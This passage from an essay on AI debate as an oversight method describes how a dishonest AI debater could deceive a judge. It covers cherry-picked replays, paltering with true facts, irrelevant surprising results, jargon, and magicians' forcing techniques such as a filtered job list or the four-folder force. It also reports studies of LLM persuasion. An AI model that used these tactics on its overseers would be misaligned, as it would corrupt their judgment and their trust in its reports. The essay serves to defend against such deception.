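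When arguing for the theory, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points, and the standard version raised it by 11.9. The researchers then told the standard version to use only accurate and truthful arguments, and the increase fell to 4.55 points. Arguments against the theories still lowered belief by 11 points, about as much as before.

Some of this improvement, which seems to favor honest debaters, came from the model changing sides. In 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory accurately, it didn't try to and often argued the opposite, and belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points. Where it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as the standard version's. That figure is the better guide to a debate, since a debater rewarded in training for winning has no reason to change sides.

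Even with the accuracy instruction, an automated fact-checker rated 5.9% of the model's claims as false, compared with 22.8% without it. But belief also rose by about 5 points in the most accurate quarter of these conversations, so false claims are unlikely to explain the whole effect. Costello and colleagues think the model was paltering, or using true statements to create a false impression. In the experiments without the accuracy instruction, a second conversation that rebutted the model's false claims brought belief below its starting level. That result may not carry over to a debater that selects true facts, because there would be no false claims to rebut.

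Allen, Tohidi and colleagues (2025) compared selection with lying in *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts*. They used language models to write articles that portrayed a subject positively or negatively. Each article used facts selected from mainstream media, exaggerations, or fabrications. In a randomized experiment, the lies had a large effect on readers' feelings and opinions, but no larger than the selected facts did.

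Giving up lies hurt the AI's performance badly in one experiment and not at all in the other, perhaps because the supply of true evidence differed. Fact-checking rated 91% of the conspiracy theories as false, and a false conspiracy theory probably has few good facts in its favour. Mainstream news coverage usually contains enough true material for both a flattering article and a damning one. If this is right, a rule against lying protects the judge best when true support for the wrong answer is scarce, and would offer less protection against the scheduling archive, which contains 100 pieces of such support.

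Models don't always leave out inconvenient facts when they have a reason to. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) tested 12 model configurations, including versions of GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek v4, on 160 scenarios in which someone had to make a decision. Each scenario came with three favourable facts and three adverse ones. The model wrote one summary under neutral instructions and another in a role such as enrolment specialist for a health-plan program that aimed to enrol more families.

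The models included 99.6% of adverse facts in the neutral summaries and 98.5% in the goal-driven ones. Llama 3.1 8B dropped the most but still kept 95.8%. The distortion came mainly from ordering and framing. The models moved favourable facts towards the top, and an annual limit of $8,900 on a family's costs became "just $8,900". Readers who didn't know which summary was which judged the goal-driven one more misleading 56% of the time among the most distorted pairs and 14% of the time among the least distorted.

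Selection can still be a problem with AI debaters. A model summarizing six facts can easily include them all, and leaving one out would be conspicuous, but a debater with 1,000 replays and time to show three has to leave out nearly everything. The models in JANUS also had an employer's objective and no opponent to beat, whereas debate training directly rewards whatever selection wins. The results mean that a judge can't rely on completeness as a sign of fairness, because a debater may present every fact and still arrange them to mislead.

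### Asking about the pool

The number of checks a debater ran can matter as much as the result it shows. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) gives the basic formula. If each of N independent results has probability α of looking striking by chance, the probability of having at least one striking result to show is 1 − (1 − α)^N. With α at 5% and 20 results, that is 64%, even when there is nothing to find.

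Suppose the dishonest debater doesn't know the archive, but privately replays k random jobs and shows the judge an old-program win if it finds one. The probability of finding one is 1 − 0.1^k if the old program is faster and 1 − 0.9^k if the new one is. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second.

| Jobs tried in private | Likelihood ratio | Judge's confidence in the new program |
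|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 31% |
| 2 | 5.2 | 43% |
| 5 | 2.4 | 62% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 72% |
| 20 | 1.1 | 78% |

A judge should ask how many results the debater had seen when it chose this job, and what happened on the others. The debater may lie, so its answer is most useful when the judge can check it against a complete replay log that the debater can't edit. Without a log, the judge should assume that the debater ran many replays and showed the most favorable one. An AI debater can replay jobs far faster than a judge can watch them, and twenty private attempts are enough to make the replay it shows nearly useless as evidence.

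It helps to ask which jobs the debater chose from. The dispute is about 1,000 archived jobs, but a debater might quietly consider only overnight jobs, or only a folder that someone had already sorted. Even a random draw from that folder would be unrepresentative of the full archive. Careful trials at Opower's first ten sites had the same problem, because the sites themselves were unrepresentative. It also helps to ask why the debater chose this job over neighbouring ones, since a strained answer suggests that few others supported its case.

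The most useful question is whether the debater could have shown a result like this even if its answer were wrong. In the scheduling dispute it could have, with 100 jobs to spare. The judge can work this out from the size of the pool and what the debater knows about it, before deciding whether to watch the replay. If the claim is that something never happens, the debater usually couldn't have shown such a result with a wrong answer, so the judge can take the result at face value.

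When the answers are unsatisfactory, the judge should disregard the result and go back to 80%. It shouldn't go up to 95% to punish the dishonest debater, because an honest debater that wanted to win would have picked a favourable job too. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* warns against the opposite abuse of dismissing every unwelcome fact on the grounds that somebody selected it. A judge who wants to discount a replay should be able to explain how the debater could have found it if the other answer were true.

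## Checking whether a surprising result bears on the question

A result can mislead the judge even when nobody hand-picked it, because it may have nothing to do with the question. Suppose the dishonest debater in the scheduling dispute asks how long the new program takes on an empty job, one with no work in it. The judge expects it to finish almost instantly and gives only a 5% chance to a time of two seconds, but two seconds is how long it takes. The debater then argues that a program this slow on an empty job can hardly be fast on a real one.

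But the archived jobs all take several minutes, so two seconds of start-up time almost never decides which program wins. The judge would have given the same 5% whichever program was faster.

Information theory measures surprise by how improbable someone thought a result was. In the definition that *Measuring surprisal in sound sequences* gives, the surprise of a result is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability p:

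surprise = −log₂(p)

A result that the judge thought 50% likely carries one bit of surprise, and each halving of the probability adds another. The two-second time, which the judge thought 5% likely, carries about 4.3 bits. But its likelihood ratio is 0.05 / 0.05, or 1, so the judge should remain 80% confident in the new program. The table compares this result with the replay of a randomly drawn job.

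| Result | Surprise | Likelihood ratio for the old program | Confidence in the new program afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| New program takes two seconds on an empty job | 4.3 bits | 1 | 80% |
| Old program wins a random replay | 1.9 bits | 9 | 31% |
| New program wins a random replay | 0.4 bits | 1/9 | 97% |

Only the most surprising result should leave the judge's confidence unchanged. A judge who expected the new program to win will hardly be surprised when it does, but that win is as strong evidence as a win for the old program would be.

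Surprise is informative if the judge calculates it separately for each answer. The difference between the two surprises is the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. When the old program wins a random replay, someone certain that the new program is faster is surprised by 3.3 bits, and someone certain that the old one is faster by 0.15. The difference is about 3.2 bits, which is the base-2 logarithm of nine. The empty job surprises both people by 4.3 bits, so the difference is zero.

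Itti and Baldi proposed a measure of surprise that counts only changes of belief. Their "Bayesian surprise" is the gap between a person's beliefs before and after a result, measured in "wows" (Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre, *Novelty or Surprise?*, 2013). A win for the old program on a random job comes to about 0.8 wows, and the empty job comes to zero. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* gives Itti and Baldi's example of static on a television screen. Nobody could predict the exact pattern of dots in any frame, but a viewer who has realised that the signal is gone learns nothing from the next frame.

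A judge may still lose confidence after the empty job. Having been wrong about the start-up time, it may wonder what else it has got wrong, much as Ranney and Clark's students came to doubt their own knowledge. It may also note that the result had only a 5% chance if the new program is faster, without working out the chance if the old one is faster. If it assumes that chance is 50%, it will use a likelihood ratio of ten, and its confidence in the new program will fall to 29%.

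The doubt would be reasonable if the archived jobs were mostly one-second jobs, because a two-second start would then make the new program lose most of its replays. So the judge can't tell whether the result matters without knowing how start-up time affects the archived jobs.

### Looking at only one answer

In 1979 the psychologist Michael Doherty and three colleagues gave the name pseudodiagnosticity to the habit of collecting evidence about one hypothesis and neglecting the other. Doherty, Schiavo and colleagues (1981), in *The influence of feedback and diagnostic data on pseudodiagnosticity*, repeated their experiment with 167 psychology students and added feedback. Each student imagined finding a pot with a wide mouth and a curved handle, which came from either Coral Island or Shell Island. Four stickers hid the percentage of each island's pots that had each feature, and the student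 could peel off two. To get a likelihood ratio, the student had to uncover both islands' figures for the same feature.

In the first problem, 61% of Coral's pots and 66% of Shell's had wide mouths, while 52% of Coral's and 58% of Shell's had curved handles. Both features favour Shell. A student who uncovered the two Coral figures would see that most of Coral's pots had each feature and would tend to choose Coral.

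In the control group, 20% of students uncovered a matching pair on the first of four problems, and 33% did on the last. Students in a second group had to peel off a third sticker after each answer, which guaranteed that they saw one matching pair. Their rate of choosing a matching pair themselves rose from 26% to 71%. Feedback alone helped much less, partly because an unmatched pair often led students to the right island by luck. All 41 control students who had just found the right island by luck chose an unmatched pair again on the final problem.

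Training in a relevant profession may not help much. *On people's understanding of the diagnostic implications of probabilistic data* (Doherty, Chadwick and colleagues, 1996) describes an earlier test of 65 advanced medical students. The students learned that a patient had a fever and a rash, and that 84% of people with disease A get a rash. They could ask for one more figure before choosing between disease A and disease B. Each student saw two problems, and only 11 students asked in both how often disease B causes a rash.

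In the 1996 paper, students also had a task like a debater's. They knew that a creature was a Glom and had to choose figures that would convince a colleague that it wasn't a Fizo. In one version, 62 students could see every figure, such as the share of Gloms (85%) and of Fizos (35%) that had a certain trait, and each picked four to take back. Thirty-two students picked no pair of figures that compared the two creatures on the same trait, and 14 picked two such pairs. More than two thirds of the chosen figures described Gloms. An honest debater may therefore present one-sided evidence without meaning to, which makes it harder for a judge to recognise when a dishonest debater is doing the same.

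People do better when someone shows them both figures. In a study by Skov and Sherman that Doherty and colleagues review, participants saw the trait percentages for two species, Gloms and Fizos, side by side and chose which traits to ask about. They strongly preferred the traits that best separated the two.

Crupi, Tentori and Lombardi (2009), in *Pseudodiagnosticity Revisited*, dispute that the usual choices in this kind of experiment are mistakes. They assume that a hidden figure is equally likely to have any value. If the first figure is 65%, a second figure about the same hypothesis raises the chance of a correct final choice by 8.4 percentage points on average, while the figure that completes the likelihood ratio raises it by only 5.3. This is because a very low second figure would decisively reverse the choice. When the first figure is low, the figure that completes the ratio helps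 more, and most people chose it in an experiment with a first figure of 35%.

This is a good defence of the students, but it doesn't apply to a judge in a debate. The experimenters didn't hide figures to win an argument, whereas a dishonest debater may leave one out because of its value. Treating a missing probability as average, about 50%, cuts the judge's confidence to 29% after the empty job.

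### Explanations that sound relevant

The dishonest debater will probably offer a reason for the two-second start, perhaps that the new program "resolves its dependency graph serially before dispatch". Even if that is true, it may have no bearing on the archived jobs.

In 2008, Weisberg and colleagues tested the appeal of irrelevant technical detail. They described psychological findings and gave each one either a real explanation or a bad one that just restated the finding. Some versions included irrelevant information about the brain, such as a remark that scans had implicated circuitry in the frontal lobe. The 81 novices and 22 neuroscience students rated bad explanations higher when they included this information, but the 48 experts did not.

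Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, ran a preregistered online version with 430 people. Irrelevant neuroscience again raised ratings mainly among those with less expertise. Participants also had trouble telling real explanations from restatements, which averaged 0.89 and 0.20 respectively on a scale from −3 to 3.

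The effect is not universal, even among students. In the classroom part of the same project, 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one explanation of a single finding on a scale from −2 to 2. Adding the neuroscience barely changed the average rating for the bad explanation, from −0.04 to 0.07, and lowered the average for the good one from 0.83 to 0.28.

Bennett and McLaughlin (2023), in *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)*, combined 60 experiments with 13,088 participants and found an average effect of a quarter of a standard deviation, with signs of publication bias and wide variation between studies. The effect was weaker when participants gave a jury verdict or judged how convincing something was than when they rated their own satisfaction or understanding. The smaller effects are the better guide to a debate. Pictures seem to matter even less than text. Michael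 et al. (2013) combined an influential earlier experiment with ten of their own and concluded that a brain image has little or no influence on whether people agree with an article.

Hearing both sides may not remove the effect. *Idea Technology and Ideology* describes a study in which people compared a good explanation with a bad one. They usually chose the good one, except when only the bad one mentioned neuroscience. An honest debater who explains things plainly may be at the same disadvantage against an opponent who uses jargon.

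A judge's existing opinion also affects how impressive the science seems. *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* (Scurich and Shniderman, 2014) reports two experiments in which people read about a neuroscience study whose outcome either fitted or contradicted their beliefs. Participants found the same neuroscience persuasive when they liked the outcome and criticised it when they didn't. The judge in the scheduling dispute, who already favours the new program, may therefore resist an irrelevant explanation of its faults. A judge who already believes the wrong answer is less likely to resist an irrelevant explanation that supports it.

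### Whether surprise spreads to other subjects

None of the neuroscience experiments involved a failed prediction. *Expectancy violations promote learning in young children* (Stahl and Feigenson, 2017) tested whether a surprise helps people learn about whatever comes next or only about the thing that surprised them. The participants were children aged three to six at a science museum in Maryland.

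An experimenter used trick props to make a toy seem to jump from one cup to another, or a green doll seem to turn orange inside a bag. In the expected versions, the final scene was the same but had an obvious cause, such as the experimenter swapping the cups while the child watched. Each child saw one surprising event and one expected event, and the experimenter taught a made-up word after each. The child then had to pick the right object from three, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

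| What the new word described | Children | Correct after a surprising event | Correct after an expected event |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the cups or bag had done | 38 | 68% | 34% |
| The cups or bag | 54 | 56% | 37% |
| An object nearby that played no part | 38 | 47% | 42% |

The last row comes from the fourth experiment, in which an "innocent bystander" object sat in plain view throughout the event. Seven children learned its name only after the surprising event, and five only after the expected one. Surprise seems to have directed the children's learning towards the surprising object without making them more receptive in general. However, 38 children are too few to rule out a small effect on learning the bystander's name.

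The new program is both the thing that surprised the judge and the subject of the dispute, so a surprise about its start-up time may affect what the judge learns about its other properties too. Stahl and Feigenson speculate that surprise will improve learning about any hidden property of the surprising object. If this holds for adults, the judge will be especially receptive to whatever the debater says next about the program, including a false claim that it is slow on archived jobs.

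### Asking both debaters what they expect

A judge can catch many irrelevant results by having both debaters separately write down their forecasts before the check, and counting a result for either debater only if their forecasts differed. Two debaters who know the programs well will both write "about two seconds" for the empty job. The two-second time surprises the judge but matches both forecasts, so the judge has no reason to hold it against the new program.

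The closest evidence that this might help is the 1981 experiment with the pots, in which the third sticker made students look at a figure for the other island. But those students were choosing evidence for themselves, and nobody was trying to deceive them.

A dishonest debater gains nothing by inventing a disagreement, because if it writes "half a second" for the empty job, the result contradicts its own forecast and matches its opponent's. It can gain by hiding a real disagreement. Before a random replay, the honest debater gives the new program a 90% chance of winning. A debater who really believed in the old program would give the new one 10%, but the dishonest debater can also write 90%. The forecasts then agree, so the rule discards the replay and the honest debater loses good evidence. The judge should treat the matching forecast as a concession, because a program that wins 900 of the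 1,000 jobs can't also be expected to lose nine random replays in ten.

Hedging is harder to deal with. If the dishonest debater writes 50% and the new program wins, the forecasts as written give a likelihood ratio of only 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8, and the judge's confidence in the new program rises to 88% instead of 97%. In this dispute the judge can replace the 50% with 10%, the figure the debater's answer implies. The judge won't have such a figure in most real disputes. A debater who says its answer is compatible with any result should have to name a result that would count against it.

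The test can also reward a debater for knowing an irrelevant fact. If the dishonest debater has privately timed an empty job, while the honest debater has never run one and guesses a tenth of a second, their forecasts differ and an irrelevant result counts for the wrong side. Each debater should therefore forecast the result twice, once assuming each answer is true. The dishonest debater then has to explain why an empty job would take less time if the new program were faster on the archive. If it can't, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the result supports neither answer.

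Tying the forecasts to the answers also keeps the test from discarding decisive evidence. Both debaters know the archive, so both expect a full count to show the new program winning 900 jobs. If they recorded only that expectation, their forecasts would match and the count would favour neither debater, even though it would settle the dispute. When the judge asks what each answer implies, the dishonest debater has to write that the old program wins 900, so the forecasts differ and the count can favour one side.

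This test doesn't detect hand-picking. For a single archived job, an old-program win has a 90% chance under one answer and a 10% chance under the other, so the replay looks highly relevant even if the debater searched for a job with that result. The judge still has to ask how the debater chose the job.

Sometimes the debaters disagree about what the results mean even though they agree on every result. Suppose the firm had never defined "faster", and the new program was a few seconds faster on each of 900 short jobs but hours slower on each of 100 long ones. Both debaters could correctly predict every replay, so more replays wouldn't settle the disagreement. The judge would have to find out whether the firm cares more about how many jobs run faster or about the total time.

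The dishonest debater may also claim a connection that the honest debater denies. It might say that a slow start reveals careless programming throughout, and give the two-second result a 1% chance if the new program is faster and a 20% chance if the old one is. The honest debater gives it a 5% chance in both cases. The first pair of figures would cut the judge's confidence in the new program from 80% to 17%, while the second would leave it at 80%. The judge can't tell from the timing which pair to use, so the debaters first have to argue about whether slow-starting programs also tend to be slow on long jobs. They may be able to check that on other programs.

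## Recognising misdirection in how a demonstration is staged

A judge who knows to ask who picked the job can still get the wrong answer. Suppose the dishonest debater in the scheduling dispute offers a list of 20 jobs of different lengths, from several departments and years, and invites the judge to choose any of them. The judge chooses the fourteenth, predicts that the new program will win, and sees it lose.

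The judge chose freely from 20 jobs, but the debater knows the result of every job in the archive and listed only jobs that the old program wins. The replay is therefore no better evidence than one the debater picked outright, though the judge may mistake its own choice for a random draw from the archive.

Stage magicians specialise in choices like this one, and psychologists have started to measure how well their methods work.

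### What magicians steer

*A psychologically-based taxonomy of misdirection* (Kuhn, Caffaratti and colleagues, 2014) sorts magicians' methods by the mental process they interfere with. To work out a trick, a spectator has to see the secret action, remember it, and reason correctly about what it did, so a magician needs to disrupt only one of these steps.

Magicians misdirect perception mostly by controlling where people look, when they pay attention, and how much attention they have to spare. People watch less closely just after a joke, for example, and a spectator who is busy counting face cards will miss things happening elsewhere. Misdirection of memory makes people forget or misremember what they saw. The magician may wait between the secret action and the effect, or recap the trick and include a false claim, such as that the spectator shuffled the cards.

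Misdirection of reasoning works even on people who saw and remember everything. Spectators tend to assume that a trick has one fixed ending, so the magician can prepare a prediction for each possible choice and reveal only the one that fits. They also assume that the trick starts when the magician says it does, although the magician may have gathered information about them before the show.

*Problems with the mapping of magic tricks* disputes that this three-way division is any "more natural" than others, since the concepts are fuzzy and a single trick can fit several categories. But a judge needs only a usable checklist, and it makes sense to include forcing, which means steering a spectator's choice. Kuhn and colleagues leave it out because they don't count it as misdirection.

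| What the performer steers | On stage | In a written debate about the two programs |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Pockets a prop while people laugh at a joke | Puts the one important line in the middle of a very long log |
| Memory | Tells the spectator that she shuffled the cards | Writes "you chose this job from the whole archive" |
| Reasoning | Prepares a prediction for every choice and opens the right one | Prepares a story for each possible result and tells the one that fits |
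| Choice | Offers a free choice that always leads to the same card | Offers a free choice of 20 jobs that the old program wins |

### Choices that feel free

Pailhès and Kuhn (2020), in *The apparent action causation*, distinguish two ways to force a card. One is to influence which card the spectator chooses, which sometimes fails. In one study they cite, spectators took the intended card from the magician's hands 45% of the time. In another, the magician flicked through the deck and showed one card slightly longer than the rest, and 98% of people chose it. The other way is to leave the choice free but make sure it has no effect on the outcome. The filtered list of jobs is an example of this second type, which doesn't depend on guessing what the judge will do.

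Pailhès and Kuhn tested a simple force of the second type. A participant cuts the deck, and the experimenter lays the bottom pile crosswise on the top pile. A moment later she lifts it off, points to the card underneath, and tells the participant to take "their card", which was on top of the deck from the start. Only two of 30 people realised that their cut had made no difference. On average, people felt as much control over this card as others felt over a card they had really cut to.

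This trick fooled most people even without the distraction that magicians believe it depends on. When Pailhès and Kuhn asked 91 magicians to rate the factors behind its success from 0 to 100, a delay after the crossing came first, at 82, and distracting the spectator during the delay came second, at 80. The experimenter tried the trick on 90 people, using both the delay and the distraction, only the delay, or neither. Just four people saw through it, and they were spread across all three versions. The experimenter then numbered the backs of the cards, so that anyone could see which card had been on top. Five of 30 people noticed. Even when she left out the crossing and pointed to the old top card, 16 of 30 did not notice. They had expected to receive the card they cut to, and assumed that they had.

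A judge offered a list of jobs may make the same mistake, assuming that choosing from the list means choosing from the whole archive. Nothing in the replay contradicts that assumption.

In *The Magician's Choice*, Pailhès, Kumari and Kuhn studied a force that relies on ambiguous instructions. The experimenter lays out four cards and asks the participant to touch two. If the target card is one of them, she keeps those two and removes the others. If it isn't, she removes the touched cards. She then asks the participant to touch one of the remaining two, and again keeps or removes it as needed. Because she said "touch" and never "choose", it looks reasonable either to keep or to remove the touched cards.

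None of the 97 people analysed in the first experiment worked out what had happened, nor did any of the 50 in the second, who went through the procedure three times. Both groups rated the effect of their choices on the final card at a little over 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, though their choices had no effect. The rating didn't fall significantly with repetition.

The third experiment used holiday destinations. Forty people went through the usual procedure and ended up with Paris. The experimenter told another 44 at the outset that they would get Paris, then had them touch destinations anyway. The first group rated the effect of their choices at 62 and the second at 44. Eleven people in the second group forgot what they had been told and were surprised when they opened a written prediction that read "You will choose Paris". Pailhès and colleagues suspect that the wording of the prediction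 helped them misremember.

People who thought they had chosen Paris did not like it any more than people who knew they hadn't. So making a forced choice feel free may not make the result more attractive. But a dishonest debater only needs the judge to stop wondering where the task came from.

The card version is easy to adapt to a debate. Suppose the archive has four folders, and the old program wins most of the jobs in only one of them, the overnight folder. The debater asks the judge to name two folders. If the overnight folder is one of them, the debater writes, "Good, we'll test one of those." If not, it writes, "Good, we'll set those aside." It then asks the judge to name one of the two remaining folders, and again keeps or sets aside the judge's choice as needed. The judge makes two decisions, but the replay comes from the overnight folder whatever the judge picks.

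### Explanations that hide the method

Magicians also give audiences a false explanation for a trick. Kuhn and colleagues describe one in which an egg vanishes from a cloth bag. The egg is in a secret compartment of the bag, but the magician pretends to sneak it under one arm, so the audience pays little attention when the magician shows them the seemingly empty bag.

In a 2016 experiment, described in *Magic and cognition* (De Lucas and Duñabeitia, 2026), a review of 55 studies, Thomas and Didierjean tested how well such false solutions work. Participants saw a card trick with a very simple method, which was to use only identical cards. Hearing one false and unlikely explanation was enough to stop people from finding it. Even when the experimenters then invited participants to look for an alternative to the explanation they had already ruled out, 80% failed. They assumed no simpler solution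 existed.

In the scheduling dispute, the simple solution is that the debater listed only jobs the old program wins. After the replay, the debater might explain that the new program handles large files badly. The judge may then spend its effort checking whether that is true of this job, and even if it rejects the explanation, it may still not think about the list. A debater could also imitate the egg trick by letting the judge discover a minor fault, such as the list leaving out jobs from the past month. A judge who has caught one small omission may stop looking for a larger one.

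In *Fake science*, Lan, Mohr and colleagues (2018) measured how a false explanation affects people's beliefs. Ninety psychology undergraduates at Tsinghua University in Beijing watched their lecturer hide a coin in one hand, out of a performer's sight. The performer found it four times out of four. He or she claimed to use suggestion, muscle reading and micro-expressions (tiny facial movements), but really used a conjuring device that showed where the coin was.

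Before and after the demonstration, the students rated 15 statements about whether the principles behind five supposed skills were sound, whether the performer used the skills in this demonstration, and whether they would work in other situations. Belief that the performer had used the skills rose sharply (Cohen's d of 0.86), while belief that they would work in other situations rose less (0.38). Belief in the underlying principles barely changed (0.08), and that change could easily be due to chance.

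Someone guessing would find the coin four times in a row only once in 16 attempts, so the students had good reason to rule out luck. But the perfect score favours a hidden device over muscle reading. If muscle reading found the coin 70% of the time, it would succeed four times in a row with a probability of 24%, while a reliable device would succeed every time, which makes the score about four-to-one evidence for the device. The students still rated psychological skill as a better explanation than trickery.

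Every student saw the demonstration, so there was no comparison group that answered the questions twice without seeing it. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the rise came from the performance and how much from other causes, such as students guessing what the researchers hoped to find.

### Audiences who know it is a trick

Lan and colleagues told half the students that the performer belonged to a magic association and the other half that it was a psychology association. The label made no difference to how the students explained the demonstration or what they believed afterwards. Students may have overlooked the label, but the researchers report that the effect was still negligible in earlier work where they had participants write down the performer's profession.

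Researchers have found much the same with fake psychics. In 1980 Benassi, Singer and Reynolds had a magician perform seemingly psychic feats for students. Wiseman and Watt (2020) report in *Conjuring cognition* that about a third of the students who had been told they would see a magician still decided that he was psychic. Lesaffre, Kuhn and colleagues (2018) report in *Magic Performances* that more than half of the students at least considered a psychic explanation, however the performer was introduced.

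Mohr, Koutrakis and Kuhn (2015), in *Priming psychic and conjuring abilities of a magic demonstration influences event interpretation*, added a measure of paranormal belief before and after the show. A volunteer wrote the names of five living people and one dead person on slips of paper, and the performer stood a lit candle on each. The volunteer blew the candles out, and about 20 seconds later the one on the dead person's name relit itself. Both groups of students preferred trickery as an explanation, but those who had read that the performer was a psychic rated psychic powers at 2.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.1 among those who had read that he was a magician.

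Lesaffre and colleagues used ordinary tricks in the first of their three studies. To make the show more convincing in the other two, they had an actor pose as a randomly chosen volunteer and grow emotional as the performer passed on messages from a dead relative. Psychic explanations were more popular in these two studies than in the first. Across all three, 96 of the 261 students agreed both that the performer had psychic powers and that the performance was a trick.

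| Study | Did the label change how students explained the show? | Did wider beliefs rise? |
|---|---|---|
| Benassi and colleagues | Yes | Not measured before and after |
| Mohr and colleagues | Yes, by less than a point out of seven | No, they fell slightly |
| Lesaffre and colleagues | No | No |
| Lan and colleagues | No | Belief that the skills work elsewhere rose, but belief in the principles did not |

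Lan and colleagues conclude that claims which sound scientific change people's minds more easily than claims about the paranormal. That is plausible, but the studies differed in country, performer and questionnaire, and belief in the principles did not change in Beijing either. The results more consistently support the narrower conclusion that people can accept a performer's account of one event without changing their general views. A dishonest debater may need no more than this, because the judge has to decide only one dispute.

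Warning a judge that one of the debaters is dishonest may therefore offer little protection. The judge also knows less than students who were told that a performer was a magician, because it doesn't know which debater the warning applies to. Wiseman and Watt found that belief in the paranormal tended to fall when people learned how the tricks worked, which suggests that the opponent could help by explaining how a demonstration misleads.

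### What works in writing

Visual tricks mostly don't work in a written debate, because the judge can't see the debater's hands or gaze and can reread every line. De Lucas and Duñabeitia consider the research on attention the most consistent part of the field, so the best-supported findings matter least here. They matter again if the judge watches a video. For example, someone filming the melting ice could top up the glass while the camera is on the debater's face.

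A long transcript can still overload a human reader, and few judges will check every claim about what happened forty messages ago. But a judge who does check can easily catch a false recap, because the original message is still in the transcript.

Steered choices carry over almost unchanged. Distraction made no difference to the crossed-pile trick, and the four-card force depends on what the experimenter says and how they use the answer. *Would you be impressed*, a paper on using magicians' principles in chatbot conversations, gives a version that needs only words. The magician asks, "Which color is safe: red or black?" If the spectator says red, the magician takes this to mean that the red cards are safe from being thrown away. If the spectator says black, the magician takes it to mean that the black cards are safe from being picked. Either way, only red cards remain. Pailhès and colleagues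 also report using their force in an online game, where players felt in control of a story they weren't controlling.

False explanations carry over as well, since they are already made of words. A debater may even have an advantage over a magician, because people expect a debater to explain results.

These experiments tested people, usually without an opponent to point anything out. The samples were often small, with a median of 50 participants per study in De Lucas and Duñabeitia's review. An AI judge may be harder to fool with an inconsistent procedure, because it can compare the debater's two replies directly. Such a comparison doesn't help with a filtered list, because the transcript contains no inconsistency.

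### Signs to look for

When the debater supplies a list of jobs to choose from, the judge can name one that isn't on it. If the new program is faster, it will probably win when that job is replayed. An honest debater has little reason to object, so a judge should be wary of one who objects to every job outside the list.

Replaying every job on the list may not reveal that the debater cherry-picked them. If the old program wins all 20 jobs, the judge should be suspicious, because even if the old program were faster, it would win all of 20 randomly drawn jobs only about 12% of the time. But a careful debater can include two jobs that the old program loses, and the list then looks exactly like a fair sample from an archive in which the old program is faster. Magicians also fail on purpose. In Lesaffre and colleagues' second study, the performer deliberately named the wrong colour for two of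 five volunteers to make the act look more real. A few failures are therefore no evidence of honesty, and the judge still has to find out how the debater compiled the list.

The judge should also know what a choice will decide before making it. "Name two folders" is a warning sign because it leaves open whether the debater will test those folders or drop them, and the judge can ask which. The judge can also ask what the debater will conclude if the old program loses. A debater who says only after the replay that the job was "just a warm-up" had prepared more than one ending.

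Pressure to answer quickly is another sign. Magicians want fast, automatic responses and try to give the spectator no time to reflect, according to *On the cognitive bases of illusionism*. In *Subtly encouraging more deliberate decisions*, 52% of people asked to push forward one of four cards chose the one magicians expect, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Fewer did so when the experimenter reminded them that they were making a decision. A judge can give itself the same reminder, and can shuffle a list before choosing from it.

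If a debater presents an explanation together with the result, the judge should set the explanation aside until it knows how the debater found the job. Even if the judge rejects the explanation, it still has to ask what else could have produced the result, as the identical cards showed. It should start with ordinary possibilities, such as a filtered list.

A viewer can also ask what the debater did before the official start. The debater may have sorted the folders, or run the job under the old program a minute earlier so that its data was still in memory. The clock in the replay would be accurate, but the old program would have had a head start.

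Seeing a demonstration again makes it easier to spot a trick that relies on distraction, but people who went through the four-card force three times understood it no better by the end. A second job from the filtered list will produce a second win for the old program, and the judge may take that as confirmation. When asking for a repeat, the judge should change whatever the debater controlled the first time, which here is the list.

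Honest debaters do many of these things too. No judge wants to read 1,000 job descriptions, so an honest debater may offer a shortlist, explain the result and sum up what happened. The judge should be able to tell honest debaters from dishonest ones by asking for a job outside the list, because an honest debater can agree and still expect to win nine replays in ten.

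## What the opponent's rebuttal can and cannot repair

If the judge forgets to ask for a job outside the list, the honest opponent can still challenge the demonstration. It knows the archive as well as the dishonest debater does, and it loses the debate if the demonstration convinces the judge. It can point out that the list contained only jobs the old program wins, replay a job the new program wins, or explain how the trick worked. Whether that is enough depends on how much the opponent knows and how much it can show the judge.

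In economic theory, competition of this kind can bring out the whole truth. In 1986 Milgrom and Roberts studied parties who want to influence a decision and can withhold facts but can't lie about them. According to the summary in *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011), they found that if some party always wants the truth known, whatever it is, then all of it comes out in the only equilibrium. A debate with an honest debater meets that condition. In the scheduling dispute, the honest debater would present the results of all 1,000 jobs, and the dishonest debater's choice of replays would no longer matter.

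Gentzkow and Kamenica also show how competition can fail. In their example, two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for any given customer. Half the customers buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy the better one only if it is more likely than not to work. Each company can let customers find out whether its own drug works for them, or stay silent. If both stay silent, each sells to 25% of customers. If only one discloses, its share drops to 20% and its silent rival's rises to 40%. If both disclosed, each would sell to 34%. But each company sells more by staying silent, whatever its rival does, so both stay silent and customers learn nothing.

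The result changes if each company can also disclose the facts about its rival's drug, because full disclosure is then an equilibrium. In general, competition is guaranteed not to reduce what the audience learns only if each party can produce on its own any more informative outcome that the parties could reach together. So in a debate, the honest debater needs access to every check the dishonest debater can run. If only the dishonest debater can use the test machine, the honest debater can't supply the replays its opponent leaves out.

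The theory also assumes that the audience can take in everything without effort, so nobody can hide an important fact among useless ones. That assumption doesn't hold for a judge who only has time for a few replays.

### Two debaters choosing pixels

Irving and colleagues used their image game to test competition between debaters who can reveal only a little evidence. Two programs see a handwritten digit that the judge can't see. The honest one names the correct digit and the liar names another. They then take turns revealing one bright pixel at a time, up to a total of four or six. The judge is a neural network that learned to recognise digits from randomly chosen bright pixels.

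With six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

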